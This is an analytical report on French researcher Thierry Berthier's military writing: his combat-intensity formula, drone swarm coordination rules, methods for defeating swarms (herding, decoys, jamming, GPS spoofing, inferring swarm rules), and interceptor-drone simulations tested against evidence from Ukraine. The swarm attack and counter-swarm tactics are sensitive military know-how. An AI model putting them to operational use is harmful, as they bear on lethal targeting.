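# Thierry Berthier on military robots, drone swarms and the speed of combat

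## Who Thierry Berthier is and how he measures the intensity of combat

Thierry Berthier is a French mathematician who studies armed robots, drone swarms and counter-drone defence, which involves detecting, identifying and neutralising hostile drones. He works at CReC, the research centre of the Saint-Cyr military academy, which trains officers for the French Army. He also founded BlackSoft, a company that sells combat simulators and interceptor drones. Two of his proposals recur throughout his writing on robots in war. One is a formula for combat intensity, the weighted amount of combat activity per unit of space and time. The other is a six-level scale of automation for armed systems, from full remote control to autonomy that no human can switch off. Both bear on whether people can still command a fight that machines conduct very fast.

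He came to the subject from cyber security. *Cyber security*, an undated University of Limoges interview, introduced him as a lecturer in mathematics and a researcher with Saint-Cyr's chair of cyber defence. He was then studying what he calls "hoax-crash" attacks, in which someone publishes false financial news to sink a company's share price. His example was Vinci, a French construction group whose shares lost over 18% within four minutes of a false report. He saw a similar risk of fast, automatic chain reactions in defence, warning that autonomous systems set off one after another could "get into resonance" and become unstable with nobody supervising them.

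On the title slide of a 2021 conference talk, *Combat de haute intensité, unités robotisées et cybersécurité*, Berthier listed himself as head of the security, AI and robotics group at Hub France IA, a French AI association; scientific director of Drones4Sec, a European professional federation for security drones; and associate researcher at CReC. His undated contributor profile at Polytechnique Insights, *Thierry Berthier*, lists the same three posts. In May 2026, BLACKSOFT's site, *Counter-UAS · Air-to-Air Interception*, listed him as the company's founder and a counter-drone researcher at CReC, so those two roles look current. The evidence for his posts at Hub France IA and Drones4Sec is older or undated, and he may have left them.

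He has published on automation levels in *Revue Défense Nationale*, a French defence journal, and presented work at defence conferences. He gives the fullest account of his intensity measure in a 2022 article, *Le combat haute intensité*, which the French Army posted on its website with a notice that the article does not represent the army's official position.

### Building the measure

Soldiers and politicians use "high-intensity combat" loosely, usually for large-scale war between well-equipped forces. Berthier objects that nobody can call a fight high-intensity without a scale to measure it on. He finds the same vagueness in "high-frequency" trading, where computers buy and sell shares at great speed, and in "big data" and "high-performance" computing. He argues that each of these terms needs suitable metrics before it means anything. His comparison between combat and trading is only about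 vocabulary, but at the end of the article he borrows the traders' phrase to describe robots fighting together in "high-frequency mode", and the formula he builds does reward speed.

Berthier starts with a cube of space with side *a* and volume V = *a*³, and a period of time T. Because much of the cube may be empty, he lets the analyst flatten it onto a surface of area S.

Next comes a list of everything that happens in the box during the period. He writes it as a vector, A = (a₁, a₂, …, a_N), in which each entry counts one kind of action. His examples are rounds of 5.56 mm ammunition, 12.7 mm cartridges, RPG-7 warheads, mortar shells and activated aerial drones. Further entries cover electromagnetic activity such as jamming, then cyberattacks, then intelligence and psychological operations. He wants the list to be exhaustive, so N is very large.

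A rifle round and a mortar shell are not equivalent, so a second vector, P = (p₁, p₂, …, p_N), assigns each kind of action a weight for its power. Multiplying each count by its weight and adding up the results gives what Berthier calls the "energy" of the combat:

E = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + p_N a_N

This is not energy in joules, and the "power" in P is not power in the physicist's sense. E is a weighted tally. Berthier's slides then define two intensities, one by volume and one by surface:

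I = E / (V × T)  and  J = E / (S × T)

The surface version has the same form as intensity in physics, which is energy per unit of area per unit of time.

In an invented example, two sides fight for one hour over one square kilometre. They fire 2,000 rifle rounds with a weight of 1 each and 10 mortar shells with a weight of 200 each, and launch 5 attack drones with a weight of 500 each. The energy is 2,000 + 2,000 + 2,500 = 6,500, and the surface intensity is 6,500 per km² per hour. If the same exchange takes ten minutes, the energy is still 6,500, but T falls to a sixth of an hour and the intensity rises to 39,000.

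Because the measure divides by T, a force that delivers its whole attack in minutes scores far higher than one that spreads the same attack over a day, provided the analyst sets T to match the attack. If T is a full hour, the score for the ten-minute exchange in the example drops back to 6,500. Speed matters for the weapons that interest Berthier most, swarms of explosive drones, which he writes can saturate a space for a very short time and rout the defence.

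Berthier also offers an instantaneous version, which should catch such peaks. He lets the counts and weights vary with time, so that energy becomes E(t), and the slides divide E(t) by V × T. He does not specify whether a count at time *t* is a running total or a rate. If it is a running total and the weights stay constant, the result rises to the ordinary intensity at the end of the period and never shows a peak. If it is a rate, the peak does show, but dividing by T gives units that don't match those of the ordinary intensity. Using rates and dividing only by V would fix this.

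### Interactions and separate intensities

The plain sum treats every action as independent. Ten drones count for ten times as much as one, and a jammer adds to the total even if it only grounds the drones beside it. Berthier therefore gives a non-linear version, E = ⟨F(A), Q⟩, where the angle brackets stand for the same multiplying and adding as before. The operator F transforms the list of actions before they are weighted, and Q is a set of weights adapted to F. With a suitable F, artillery guided by a reconnaissance drone could count for more than the guns and the drone would separately. Berthier says F is meant to measure interactions between actions more finely, but he does not propose a particular F.

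He then splits the total by type of weapon, into groups for artillery, ground robots, aerial robots (drones, swarms and loitering munitions), robotic vessels on and under the sea, electronic warfare, cyber operations and intelligence. Dividing each group's energy by space and time gives its "categorical" intensity. He sees a need for this split because armies used drones widely in the wars in Syria and Yemen and between Armenia and Azerbaijan. In the invented hour above, drones supply 38% of the energy and mortars 31%. He also splits the total by his six levels of automation, so that an analyst could separate fighting by remotely piloted machines from fighting by autonomous ones.

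According to the slides, the categories can be used to measure how far some weapon systems dominate others, and each adversary's success or failure depends on the balance among robotic, cyber and electronic intensities. The formula doesn't distinguish between sides, though, so an analyst comparing two adversaries would have to compute everything separately for each army.

The split is also hard to apply to the non-linear version. When F combines artillery and reconnaissance in a single term, that term belongs to neither category alone, and Berthier gives no rule for dividing it between them. Yet these joint effects are much of the reason for using robots alongside other weapons.

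Cyber operations raise a different difficulty, since an attack on a drone's software may have no clear location inside a cube. In 2021 Berthier allowed for a "hypercube" that adds a fourth, cyber dimension to length, width and height. He did not give a unit for distance along that dimension, so nobody can calculate the hypercube's volume. The 2022 article uses only the ordinary cube.

### Two battles and the size of the box

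Berthier says the measure applies to any conflict, past or future, and illustrates it with two historical battles. At Gergovia, in 52 BC, Julius Caesar brought six legions, or 36,000 men, against more than 50,000 Gauls. Berthier places the fighting in a square with sides of 5 km and notes that it lasted less than a day. At Borghetto, on 30 May 1796, Napoleon Bonaparte's 28,000 French soldiers fought 18,000 Austrians. For this battle, Berthier uses a square with sides of 40 km and a period of 24 hours. He says energy is the hardest quantity to estimate at Gergovia because it has to include every sword, arrow and catapult ball. He does not compute an intensity for either battle.

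A rough calculation is possible if we count every soldier as one unit of energy and assume both battles last one day. The figures below are this report's calculations, not Berthier's.

| Battle and side of the box | Soldiers | Per km² per day | Per km³ per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gergovia, 5 km | 86,000 | 3,440 | 688 |
| Borghetto, 40 km | 46,000 | 29 | 0.7 |
| Borghetto, 5 km | 46,000 | 1,840 | 368 |

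With Berthier's boxes, Gergovia is about 120 times as intense as Borghetto by surface area. If Borghetto is instead put in a 5 km square, assuming all its soldiers fit there, the ratio falls to 1.9. This drop comes only from changing the boundary around Borghetto. The volume measure is even more sensitive to the choice of box. With the original boxes, its ratio is about 960, because a cube 40 km high contains a lot of empty air.

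It is hard to see why Borghetto should have the larger box. Berthier describes the fighting as confined to a small area near the village of Valeggio sul Mincio, yet the box covers 1,600 km². He may have meant to include the armies' movements before and after the clash, but then Gergovia's box would have to include them too for the two battles to be comparable.

The choice of period, T, has a similar effect. If the fighting at Gergovia took six hours and T were six hours instead of a day, the battle's intensity would quadruple. The weights also matter, because counting each soldier as one unit treats a legionary with a sword as equal to a soldier with a musket and cannon support. In equal 5 km boxes, Borghetto is more intense than Gergovia if each soldier at Borghetto counts for more than about 1.9 soldiers at Gergovia. In Berthier's original boxes, each would have to count for more than about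 120.

### What the measure can be used for

The formula comes with no published set of weights, and the choice of weights can reverse a conclusion about modern weapons too. In the invented hour of fighting, reducing the weight given to a drone from 500 to 100 cuts the drones' share of the energy from 38% to 11%. Analysts could therefore choose a weight that confirms what they already believe about the importance of drones. To settle the question, they would need weights based on outside evidence, such as data on the damage each weapon does.

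Berthier wrote a 2019 paper with Gérard de Boisboissel, a research engineer at CReC, and four other co-authors for a defence AI conference in Rennes. According to its French title, the paper takes an econometric approach (one using the statistical methods of economics) to the factor by which autonomous systems multiply the power of a ground combat group. Such a multiplier, if sound, could inform the weights for robots. In 2022 Berthier cites the paper as a source of metrics to go with his automation levels, but he doesn't report its method or figures, and the intensity formula uses no number from it.

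De Boisboissel's later work, *Le comportement du fantassin dans le combat robotisé* (2022), suggests one reason why a single multiplier may be hard to find. It considers how robots, including the enemy's, might affect the behaviour of infantry in combat. If a robot makes the soldiers around it bolder, or the soldiers facing it more fearful, part of its power lies in what those soldiers do, and a fixed weight on the robot will not include it. This is a reason to use the non-linear version and to specify F.

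Berthier set out to give "high intensity" a precise meaning, but his scale also lacks a threshold at which combat becomes high-intensity. In *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité* (2022), another paper in the CReC series, Dominique Lambert describes conflicts in which many hostile autonomous systems arrive at once to saturate the defences, creating threats that humans could no longer face even with decision-support software. Lambert gives no number, but he ties high intensity to the limit of what people can cope with. Berthier's measure does not include such a limit, so a thousand rifle shots in a minute and a few fast drones could score the same while making very different demands on a commander.

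Berthier says he wants to use intensity as a parameter in simulations, to check the army's doctrine for engaging its units and robots and to evaluate the algorithms that coordinate swarms. This use is narrower than comparing wars across two thousand years, and it suits the formula better because the programmer knows every count in A exactly and can hold the box, the period and the weights fixed from one run to the next. A planner could then raise the drone intensity step by step and record when a given defence fails. Arbitrary weights would still affect where on the scale the failure appeared, but two defences could be compared on equal terms if they faced the same simulated attacks. The planner would have to measure losses and success separately, because intensity measures only how much fighting takes place.

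## How drone swarms attack and how they can be defeated

Berthier uses "swarm" to mean a group of drones that coordinate through local rules and shared information, without a central controller steering each one. He contrasts this with a drone light show, where the drones have no autonomy and a computer on the ground tracks and directs each one. He likens the computer's job to air traffic control, since it has to keep the drones close together without letting them collide.

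The largest drone formations are light shows. In February 2026 a single computer commanded more than 22,000 drones over the Chinese city of Hefei, according to *Drone Swarms Explained*, an article by the vendor TacLink C2. By Berthier's distinction, such a show is evidence only that one computer can steer many drones when nobody is jamming or shooting at them. Guendouz (2021), however, in the French Army research note *Essaims de drones*, cited a show of 3,281 drones over Shanghai as evidence that civil industry had already mastered swarming, and had no doubt that the leading military powers would soon be able to deploy swarms in a theatre of operations.

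Central control of a drone swarm is poorly suited to war. Williams (2018) explains in *Swarm Weapons* that drones steered from a base station have to stay within its radio range, and that the station is a critical target for an enemy. If each drone communicates only with its neighbours, the group can spread much further and keep working after losses.

### From three rules to a military swarm

Berthier takes his account of swarming from Craig Reynolds, a computer scientist who modelled flocks of birds. In Ingenia's *Engineering swarm robotics*, Reynolds recalls that a flock seemed too complicated from the outside, so he imagined what a single bird would do. In 1986 he programmed three rules and found that they produced flocking:

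- **Separation:** keep a minimum distance from the nearest neighbours.
- **Alignment:** steer towards the neighbours' average heading and match their speed.
- **Cohesion:** move towards the neighbours' average position.

Berthier gives the rules in words. A common way to write them is as a single sum, which each drone recalculates many times a second:

change in velocity = s × (push away from close neighbours) + m × (neighbours' average velocity − own velocity) + c × (neighbours' average position − own position)

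The weights s, m and c set the strength of each rule. A group can turn without orders. Suppose a drone has five neighbours, four flying due north and one that has veered 30° to the east. Their average heading is about 6° east of north, so the drone turns slightly that way, and its other neighbours then respond to its turn. If the drone that veered first holds its new course, the rest gradually turn to match it. Berthier describes operators using this effect to control a whole group by steering one or a few leaders.

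The three rules don't give the swarm a destination or cover obstacles. In Berthier's account, an operator directs the swarm to an area. Avoiding obstacles requires extra rules, which can conflict with the original three. *Helping drone swarms avoid obstacles without hitting each other*, from the Swiss university EPFL, describes a risk of gridlock as drones dodge both the obstacles and one another. EPFL's engineers reduced that risk by having each drone predict its own movements and those of its neighbours.

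In the swarms Berthier describes, drones spread out to search for targets, share the positions of those they find, and divide them up so that they don't all strike the same one. They can approach from many directions at once. Some may carry sensors and others weapons, while others act as decoys or relay messages. In one case, unarmed drones scout an area and send an armed group information on how best to strike. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) had already set out the same four roles and compared such a swarm to a box of Lego, an image Berthier also uses.

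Williams programmed a simulated swarm of this kind. The drones first fly to the search area together, and any drone that detects an air defence warns those nearby so the group flies around it. On arrival they switch to an "anti-social" rule and spread out, filling any gap left by a lost drone. A drone that finds a possible target reports it to a human for approval. Once the human approves, the drone calls in others nearby to attack, and any left over go back to searching.

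### The 2018 study behind the 50% figures

Berthier writes that a 2018 US Army study showed that semi-autonomous swarming makes attack drones at least 50% more lethal and cuts their losses by 50%. His footnote cites Williams's monograph. Williams was a US Air Force major studying at an Army staff college, and the monograph carries a notice that its conclusions are the student author's own. All the results come from a computer simulation that Williams wrote.

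In the simulation, drones had 120 minutes to find and destroy 200 randomly placed targets in an area of 1,590 square miles (about 4,100 km²), defended by 50 randomly placed threats. Each drone that attacked had a 25% chance of destroying its target. Williams compared 1,000 drones that did not communicate with 800 that had the same sensors, range and weapons but used his swarm algorithm. The 1,000 separate drones destroyed 47% of the targets and the swarm destroyed 55%.

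That is 94 targets for the first group and 110 for the second. Williams doesn't calculate the rate per drone, but his numbers imply that each drone launched in the swarm destroyed 46% more targets than each separate drone. Someone may have rounded this up to "at least 50%". Williams uses 50% as a threshold instead, counting the enemy system as combat ineffective once it has lost more than half the targets.

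The claim about losses is harder to reconcile with his results. In later runs the drones only searched, and Williams reports that the swarm lost 220 aircraft and had a survival rate 9% higher than that of the non-swarming drones. If the two groups were the same sizes as in the earlier runs and he means nine percentage points, the swarm lost 27.5% of its drones and the others lost 36.5%, so swarming cut the loss rate by about a quarter. Even comparing the number of aircraft lost, 220 against 365, gives a cut of only 40%.

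Williams's experiment supports the more modest claim that communication can make identical drones more efficient in one simulated setting. He gives one figure for each group, with no margin of error, and the result depends on the targets, defences and kill probability he chose.

### The super swarm

Berthier's most alarming scenario is the super swarm, a hypothetical attack by thousands or tens of thousands of cooperating drones in the air, on the sea and under it. In his 2021 slides, he gives a range of 10,000 to 50,000 drones against an aircraft carrier or its escort group. His 2022 article describes 10,000 explosive drones attacking a carrier. In it he also writes that attacks by tens of thousands of drones would be technically feasible in 2025, and that the heads of the programme think such swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction. These claims come from different sources, and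 Berthier's attributions are partly wrong.

Berthier attributes the Super Swarm programme to the US Navy in the slides and to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in the article. The Navy is the better answer. Gizmodo, citing MIT Technology Review, describes Super Swarm as a project, named in Navy budget documents, to launch drones from submarines or aircraft to overwhelm air defences. DARPA's swarm programme was called OFFSET.

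For the carrier attack, Berthier cites a document by Isaac Kaminer, a professor at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Its title refers to strategies against "Multi-Domain Super Swarms", so Kaminer was studying how to defend against them. *Defending Against Large Drone Swarms Is Focus of Playbook* (Hoag, 2020) describes Kaminer's project as a set of simulations for planning such a defence. Hoag mentions swarms with dozens or thousands of members, but not a carrier or a figure of 10,000.

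Berthier cites a Forbes article of June 2020 for the claim about mass destruction, which didn't start with DARPA or the Navy. AviationPros' notice of that article, *U.S. Army’s New Drone Swarm May Be a Weapon of Mass Destruction*, credits the argument to Kallenborn and applies it to a swarm that the US Army was developing. Kallenborn was testing an earlier remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction because an attacker can launch as many as they want.

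Kallenborn applies the label more narrowly than Berthier, only to armed, fully autonomous swarms, because they could kill large numbers of people and could not adequately tell civilians from soldiers. Berthier calls the swarm in his carrier scenario semi-autonomous, so it would fall outside that definition. Berthier justifies the label partly by the lack of any defence against a super swarm, whereas Kallenborn thinks the variety of possible defences makes swarms a less reliable deterrent than nuclear weapons.

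The 2025 date was bold, and Berthier gives no reference for it. In 2018 Williams expected swarms of up to 1,000 drones within ten years, and he thought communication would limit their size. He calculated that about 1,000 drones could share a one-megabit radio channel if each reported its position and other data six times a second. With 10,000 drones on the same channel, each could report only once every 1.6 seconds, and a drone flying at 50 metres per second would travel 80 metres between reports. Better networks could ease this limit, and distant parts of a swarm could reuse the same channel, but building a larger swarm clearly takes more than adding drones.

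### Swarms in use by late 2026

By late 2026 the swarms known to have flown were far smaller than Berthier had forecast. In 2016 the Pentagon launched 103 small drones from fighter aircraft, and Williams reports that they coordinated without central control. 19FortyFive's *The US Military's Future* describes an OFFSET test with more than 300 drones. The US Navy was still working on planning tools in June 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy Successfully Demonstrates Swarm Mission Planning Tech* (2025) describes a demonstration that month of software for simulating different combinations of drones and sensors.

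Combat swarms are smaller still. *Drone Swarms Go to War* calls them a "battlefield staple" in Ukraine, where software from the company Swarmer lets drones decide among themselves which attacks first. One Ukrainian unit had used it more than a hundred times. But Military Machine, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, puts the usual number at three drones, with up to 25 in tests. Even a group this small meets Berthier's definition of a swarm, since the drones choose their own order of attack.

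Armies launch drones by the hundred, but the drones usually don't coordinate with one another. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* applies the term "rudimentary swarm" to mass raids by Shaheds, Iranian-designed attack drones that cost $20,000 to $50,000 each. Each Shahed follows a route loaded before launch. Kallenborn would call these raids "drones en masse" because the drones don't communicate.

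On the public evidence, Berthier's date was too early, since none of these cases comes near tens of thousands of drones cooperating in the air, on the sea and under it. But he said only that such attacks would be feasible, not that anyone would build the force, and a military could have tested larger swarms in secret.

### Turning a swarm's rules against it

Berthier argues that an enemy who knows a swarm's internal rules can use them to defeat it. His first example is collision avoidance. If every drone keeps its distance from anything nearby, a few outside drones can press the swarm together and drive it somewhere else, as sheepdogs do with a flock.

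Researchers have made herding work on a small scale. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) describes a method called StringNet, in which defending drones calculate where to meet the attackers, gather there and form a net-like line to steer them to a safe area. The exact calculation requires too much computation for large groups, so the method uses an approximation for them. *Task-Oriented Formation Decision via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with real robots in which six defenders moved two attackers to a safe area in 68 seconds, and seven moved three in 67 seconds.

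The defenders in these experiments outnumbered the attackers by at least two to one. At that ratio, a swarm of 10,000 would require at least 20,000 defenders, far more than Berthier's "few". Herding also works only if the attackers avoid outsiders. Designers could program drones to avoid only recognised members of their own swarm, but the drones would then need a reliable way to identify one another while being jammed.

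Swarms have another weakness if every drone goes for what it judges to be the most valuable target. Berthier points out that one convincing decoy can then attract them all. The swarm he describes elsewhere in the article is less vulnerable to this because its drones divide targets among themselves. Williams found a similar problem in his simulation, where he could lure the swarm into a trap by arranging threats and targets. He took this as a reason to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must authorise each use of force.

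Berthier also warns that one targeting error can cascade through the swarm. Suppose each of 100 drones has a 10% chance of mistaking a decoy for a real target. If they classify it independently, about ten will be wrong. If they all use the first drone's report, there is a 10% chance that all 100 will be wrong. The average number of mistakes is the same, but in the second case a single error can waste the entire attack. Requiring several drones to agree would help with random errors, but much less with a decoy that fools all their sensors in the same way.

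Other attacks target a drone's electronics and software. Berthier lists jamming or otherwise interfering with the link to a remote pilot, deceiving the sensors, and attacking the machine learning that more automated drones use to recognise objects. An enemy might also take over a drone and turn it against its former operator. His slides add deleting flight files and GPS spoofing, in which false satellite signals make a hovering drone miscalculate its position. They also give examples of drones used for cyberattacks, either to control a network of hijacked computers or to take over internet-connected light bulbs. Drones that coordinate can also be attacked through their links to one another. Kallenborn notes that drones without such links avoid this risk, but an enemy can still cut their connection to an operator.

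### Working out the rules in time

Defenders have to know a swarm's rules before they can exploit them. Berthier proposes sending intruder drones into the swarm as "agents provocateurs", watching how its members react and working backwards to the algorithm. Reynolds's rules help to explain why provocation is useful. When a swarm flies steadily in formation, the drones hardly change speed or direction, so many different values of the weights s, m and c would fit what an observer sees. An intruder forces the drones to react, and defenders can use the size of each reaction to help estimate the weights.

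Kaminer's group was trying to solve a version of this problem by observing the swarm. Wei Kang, a mathematician in the group, told Hoag that the drones' positions and velocities can reveal where the leader is and how the others coordinate. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) cites earlier work that trained neural networks to infer a swarm's characteristics from its members' trajectories.

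Time is the main difficulty. If defenders detect a swarm 10 km away, flying towards them at 50 metres per second, they have 200 seconds before it arrives. If they immediately launch intruders that fly at the same speed, the two groups meet after 100 seconds, which leaves 100 seconds to provoke the swarm, infer its rules and act on them. Herding two or three robots took more than 65 seconds by itself. Berthier expects a naval super swarm attack to move too fast for human reactions, with each side's software countering the other's in real time, so the inference would have to be automatic.

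Defenders can prepare part of their response before an attack. Kaminer's group planned a "playbook" of tactics for different kinds of attack, so that defenders would only have to recognise which kind they faced. *Defense Against Adversarial Swarms with Parameter Uncertainty* (2021) instead looks for the defence that gives a protected asset the best chance of survival when the swarm's exact settings are unknown. Its example uses 100 attackers, compared with 10,000 in Berthier's carrier scenario.

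An attacker can also change the rules during the attack. Williams's drones follow one set of rules on the approach, another while searching and a third when they strike, so defenders who had correctly inferred the first set could find it useless a minute later. A mass raid of Shaheds on preset routes has no shared rules to infer, because the drones don't respond to intruders or to one another. Defenders have to disrupt their navigation or physically stop them.

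## Intercepting drones, and what Berthier takes from Ukraine and other wars

Berthier drew his early lessons about drones from Syria, Libya, Yemen and Nagorno-Karabakh, the region over which Armenia and Azerbaijan fought in 2020. His 2021 slides reproduced a news report that Turkish drones had changed the course of three conflicts in 2020. The report highlighted the Bayraktar TB2, a remotely piloted aircraft that can gather intelligence, direct fighter jets to targets and fire four laser-guided missiles. Turkish drones had reportedly destroyed tanks and ammunition depots and paralysed Russian-made Pantsir air defences in Syria and Libya. In a one-line comment, Berthier called this a strategic break that required armies to update their doctrines.

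Berthier took the item second-hand from La Voix de la Turquie, Turkey's state foreign broadcaster, which was summarising a Le Monde article about the success of Turkish drone exports. The item had little to do with swarms. In the 2022 article, Berthier wrote that Armenia suffered heavy losses to groups of explosive drones, and he offered this as an example of what swarms can do. But he also described those drones as remotely piloted, so by his own definition they were not a swarm. Armenia's losses are better evidence for the value of cheap precision weapons in large numbers.

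That article appeared on 19 March 2022, less than a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but Berthier's list of recent wars does not include that war. BlackSoft, the company he founded, later modelled its threats on drones documented in Ukraine, including the Russian Orlan-10 and Orlan-30, ZALA Z-16 and Supercam. The company says the reconnaissance versions fly at less than 30 metres per second and are easiest to catch while they circle over an area. Its text is unsigned, so it is a guide to Berthier's business rather than his own argument about the war.

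BlackSoft takes several lessons from modern drone warfare. Drones have become a primary cause of casualties. Factories make them by the hundreds of thousands, so defenders have to avoid launching too many interceptors as well as too few. Attackers and defenders are competing to build faster drones and interceptors. Defenders should not use expensive missiles against cheap drones. The company cites Ukraine's own interceptors in support of this last point.

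### How the lessons compare with the evidence from Ukraine

Independent estimates support the first two lessons. Touret (2025), in *Design, Destroy, Dominate. The Mass Drone Warfare as a Potential Military Revolution*, a paper for the French think tank Ifri, attributes 60 to 70% of losses to drones. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, attributes 70 to 80% of battlefield casualties to them. Chigot and Langlois-Berthelot, in *How experience in Ukraine is redefining military balances*, give a figure of 75 to 95% of major ground destruction since 2024. The three estimates measure different things, and much of the data comes from armies at war, but drones are the leading cause in all of them. Chigot and Langlois-Berthelot also report that Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023 and 2 million in 2024, and aimed for 5 million in 2025.

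Most of those were FPV drones, which a pilot flies through video goggles. That fits Berthier's emphasis on robots better than his emphasis on swarms. In a separate study of lessons from Ukraine, Ifri finds that AI has mainly helped people fight and has rarely made decisions on its own.

Ground robots have gone further than Berthier's early examples. In April 2026 Ukraine said it had taken an enemy position with robots alone. Clubic's *L'Ukraine revendique une première* (2026) covered the claim and the billion-dollar valuation of the British-Ukrainian start-up behind the machines. The claim comes from one side in the war. Operators could also have steered each robot from a distance, so the absence of soldiers doesn't show that the robots acted by themselves.

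The evidence suggests that technical solutions do not last long. The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, reported in July 2026 that a counter to a new drone technology appears after about six weeks. Theatrum Belli's *Combattre les drones par les armes laser* (2025) cites experts who put the interval at about three months. Both intervals are short by the standards of military procurement. Lausson's *La France se dote de ses premiers drones intercepteurs Gobi Zephyr* (2026) reports that the French armed forces received their first interceptor drones, the Gobi Zephyr, in November 2026, two months after ordering them, which was quick but still longer than the Sénat's six weeks.

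Chigot and Langlois-Berthelot conclude that the side that adapts faster and keeps producing has the advantage over the side that occasionally has the better machine. BlackSoft's software could help with adaptation if the company keeps updating its threat library. But a fixed rule about speed would become outdated. An interceptor that flies 1.5 times as fast as its target would be only 1.25 times as fast if the enemy made the target 20% faster.

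### BlackSoft's simulators and the Fury

BlackSoft offers three simulators for planning interceptions. SIM-LANCH estimates how many interceptors a defender must launch to stop a given number of drones with a chosen probability. SIM-TRAJ calculates flight paths in two or three dimensions, for anything from a single chase to a "wall" of interceptors. SIM-STOCH runs an engagement many times with random outcomes, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.

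In SIM-TRAJ, the interceptors steer by proportional navigation, a standard guidance rule for missiles. If the direction from the interceptor to its target stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two are going to collide. If that direction rotates, the interceptor has to turn. BlackSoft gives the rule as:

sideways acceleration = N × closing speed × rate at which the direction rotates

The designer chooses the constant N. With N = 4, a closing speed of 25 metres per second and a rotation of 0.1 radians per second, the interceptor must accelerate sideways at 10 m/s², or about 1 G. At a closing speed of 244 metres per second, the same rotation requires about 10 G. Fast interceptors therefore need strong airframes as well as powerful engines.

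The company draws three conclusions from its simulations:

- The speed ratio, meaning the interceptor's speed divided by the target's, matters more than any other factor.
- When the ratio is low, larger numbers of slow interceptors spread through the airspace can compensate.
- Above a ratio of about 1.5, interception is nearly certain, provided the defender tracks the target in real time.

Berthier has a commercial interest in all three. BlackSoft sells the simulators, and its hardware partner, the French precision-machining firm ALM Meca, builds a jet-powered interceptor called the Fury. Both companies gain if buyers believe speed decides interceptions. UNITED24 Media's *France Develops Jet-Powered Fury Interceptor to Outrun Shahed-Type Drones Three Times Faster* (2026) identifies Berthier as an adviser to ALM Meca and quotes his remark to the magazine Challenges that Europe has "no other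 product of this type". A question to the government in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, repeats his claim and calls him the Fury's designer.

ALM Meca developed the Fury in under a year with its own money. The aircraft is about 1.1 metres long and reaches about 700 km/h. UNITED24 Media says it can turn at up to 20 G, while BlackSoft says more than 30 G. BlackSoft calculates turning radius as speed squared divided by acceleration. At 700 km/h, that gives a minimum radius of about 193 metres at 20 G and 129 metres at 30 G. The smaller radius would make it easier for the Fury to follow a drone that dodges at the last moment.

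### Why the speed ratio matters

The effect of speed is easiest to see when an interceptor chases a drone from directly behind. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (2026) describes an approach from behind as common for real interceptors. Suppose an interceptor starts 1 km behind a drone that flies straight at 50 metres per second, roughly the speed of a propeller-driven Shahed. The time to catch it is the gap divided by the difference in speed. These calculations are this report's, not BlackSoft's.

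| Interceptor's speed | Speed ratio | Time to catch the drone | Distance the drone flies meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 m/s | 1.1 | 200 s | 10 km |
| 75 m/s | 1.5 | 40 s | 2 km |
| 100 m/s | 2.0 | 20 s | 1 km |
| 194 m/s (Fury) | 3.9 | 7 s | 0.35 km |

Raising the ratio from 1.1 to 1.5 saves 160 seconds, while going from 1.5 to 2 saves only 20. This supports BlackSoft's view that speed matters a lot at low ratios and that the benefit then levels off. However, the time falls smoothly as the ratio rises, with no sudden change at 1.5.

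If an interceptor starts a distance *d* behind a drone that is a distance *D* from its target, it catches the drone in time only if the ratio of the interceptor's speed to the drone's exceeds 1 + *d*/*D*. For an interceptor starting 1 km behind, this threshold is 1.1 when the drone has 10 km left to fly, 1.5 when it has 2 km left, and 3 when it has 500 metres left. A defender who detects drones early can therefore use much slower interceptors than one who detects them late, so a single figure of 1.5 must depend on the distances and starting positions in BlackSoft's scenarios.

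The second conclusion also makes sense geometrically. An interceptor slower than the drone can't catch it from behind, but can meet it head-on if already in the right place. If the interceptor misses, it can't turn round and catch up. The defender doesn't know the drone's route in advance, so covering the possible routes takes many interceptors, and more in three dimensions than in two.

### What supports the threshold of 1.5

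BlackSoft says it validated its conclusions "across thousands of simulations" and presented the work at conferences on land and air combat, and that leading defence teams now cite it. Its site links to no paper or data, and BlackSoft doesn't publish the success rate at each speed ratio or the scenarios behind the 1.5 figure. Even thousands of simulations only show what follows from their assumptions, and checking those assumptions requires flight tests.

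Other researchers' simulations offer partial support. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports more than two million runs across three scenarios. In a battle between two swarms, the defenders won when they had about twice as many drones as the attackers, after adjusting for the qualities of the drones on each side. This is consistent with BlackSoft's claim that numbers can make up for weaker machines. But the simulations varied sensor range, weapon range and attrition rates as well as speed, and the paper doesn't rank speed above the rest.

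*Shepherd Grid Strategy* (2025) gives its simulated interceptors a top speed of 50 metres per second against 35 for the targets, a ratio of 1.43, and describes these figures as typical of current drones. The targets take evasive action, and an interceptor succeeds if it comes within 5 metres, which is a generous standard for a machine that has to ram its target. Under ideal conditions, simulated defenders can also stop almost every attacker. In *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026), they stopped 99.9% over 5,000 runs of a version without random detection failures, and a defender only had to get within a set capture distance.

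Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Technology* describes an interceptor trial held during a storm at Biscarrosse, on France's Atlantic coast. Only one interceptor, made by Alta Ares using Ukrainian technology, brought down its target. In bad weather, a high speed ratio is little help to an interceptor that can't fly or detect its target properly, which is why BlackSoft's condition about real-time tracking is so important.

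If the threshold is sound, it also weakens the case for using the Fury against slow drones. An interceptor needs to fly at only 270 km/h to reach a speed ratio of 1.5 against a 50 m/s drone. The Gobi Zephyr flies at 350 km/h, a ratio of 1.9. TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds* describes Ukrainian interceptors that reach nearly 200 mph (about 320 km/h), a ratio of 1.8, and some of the interceptors cost about $1,000 each.

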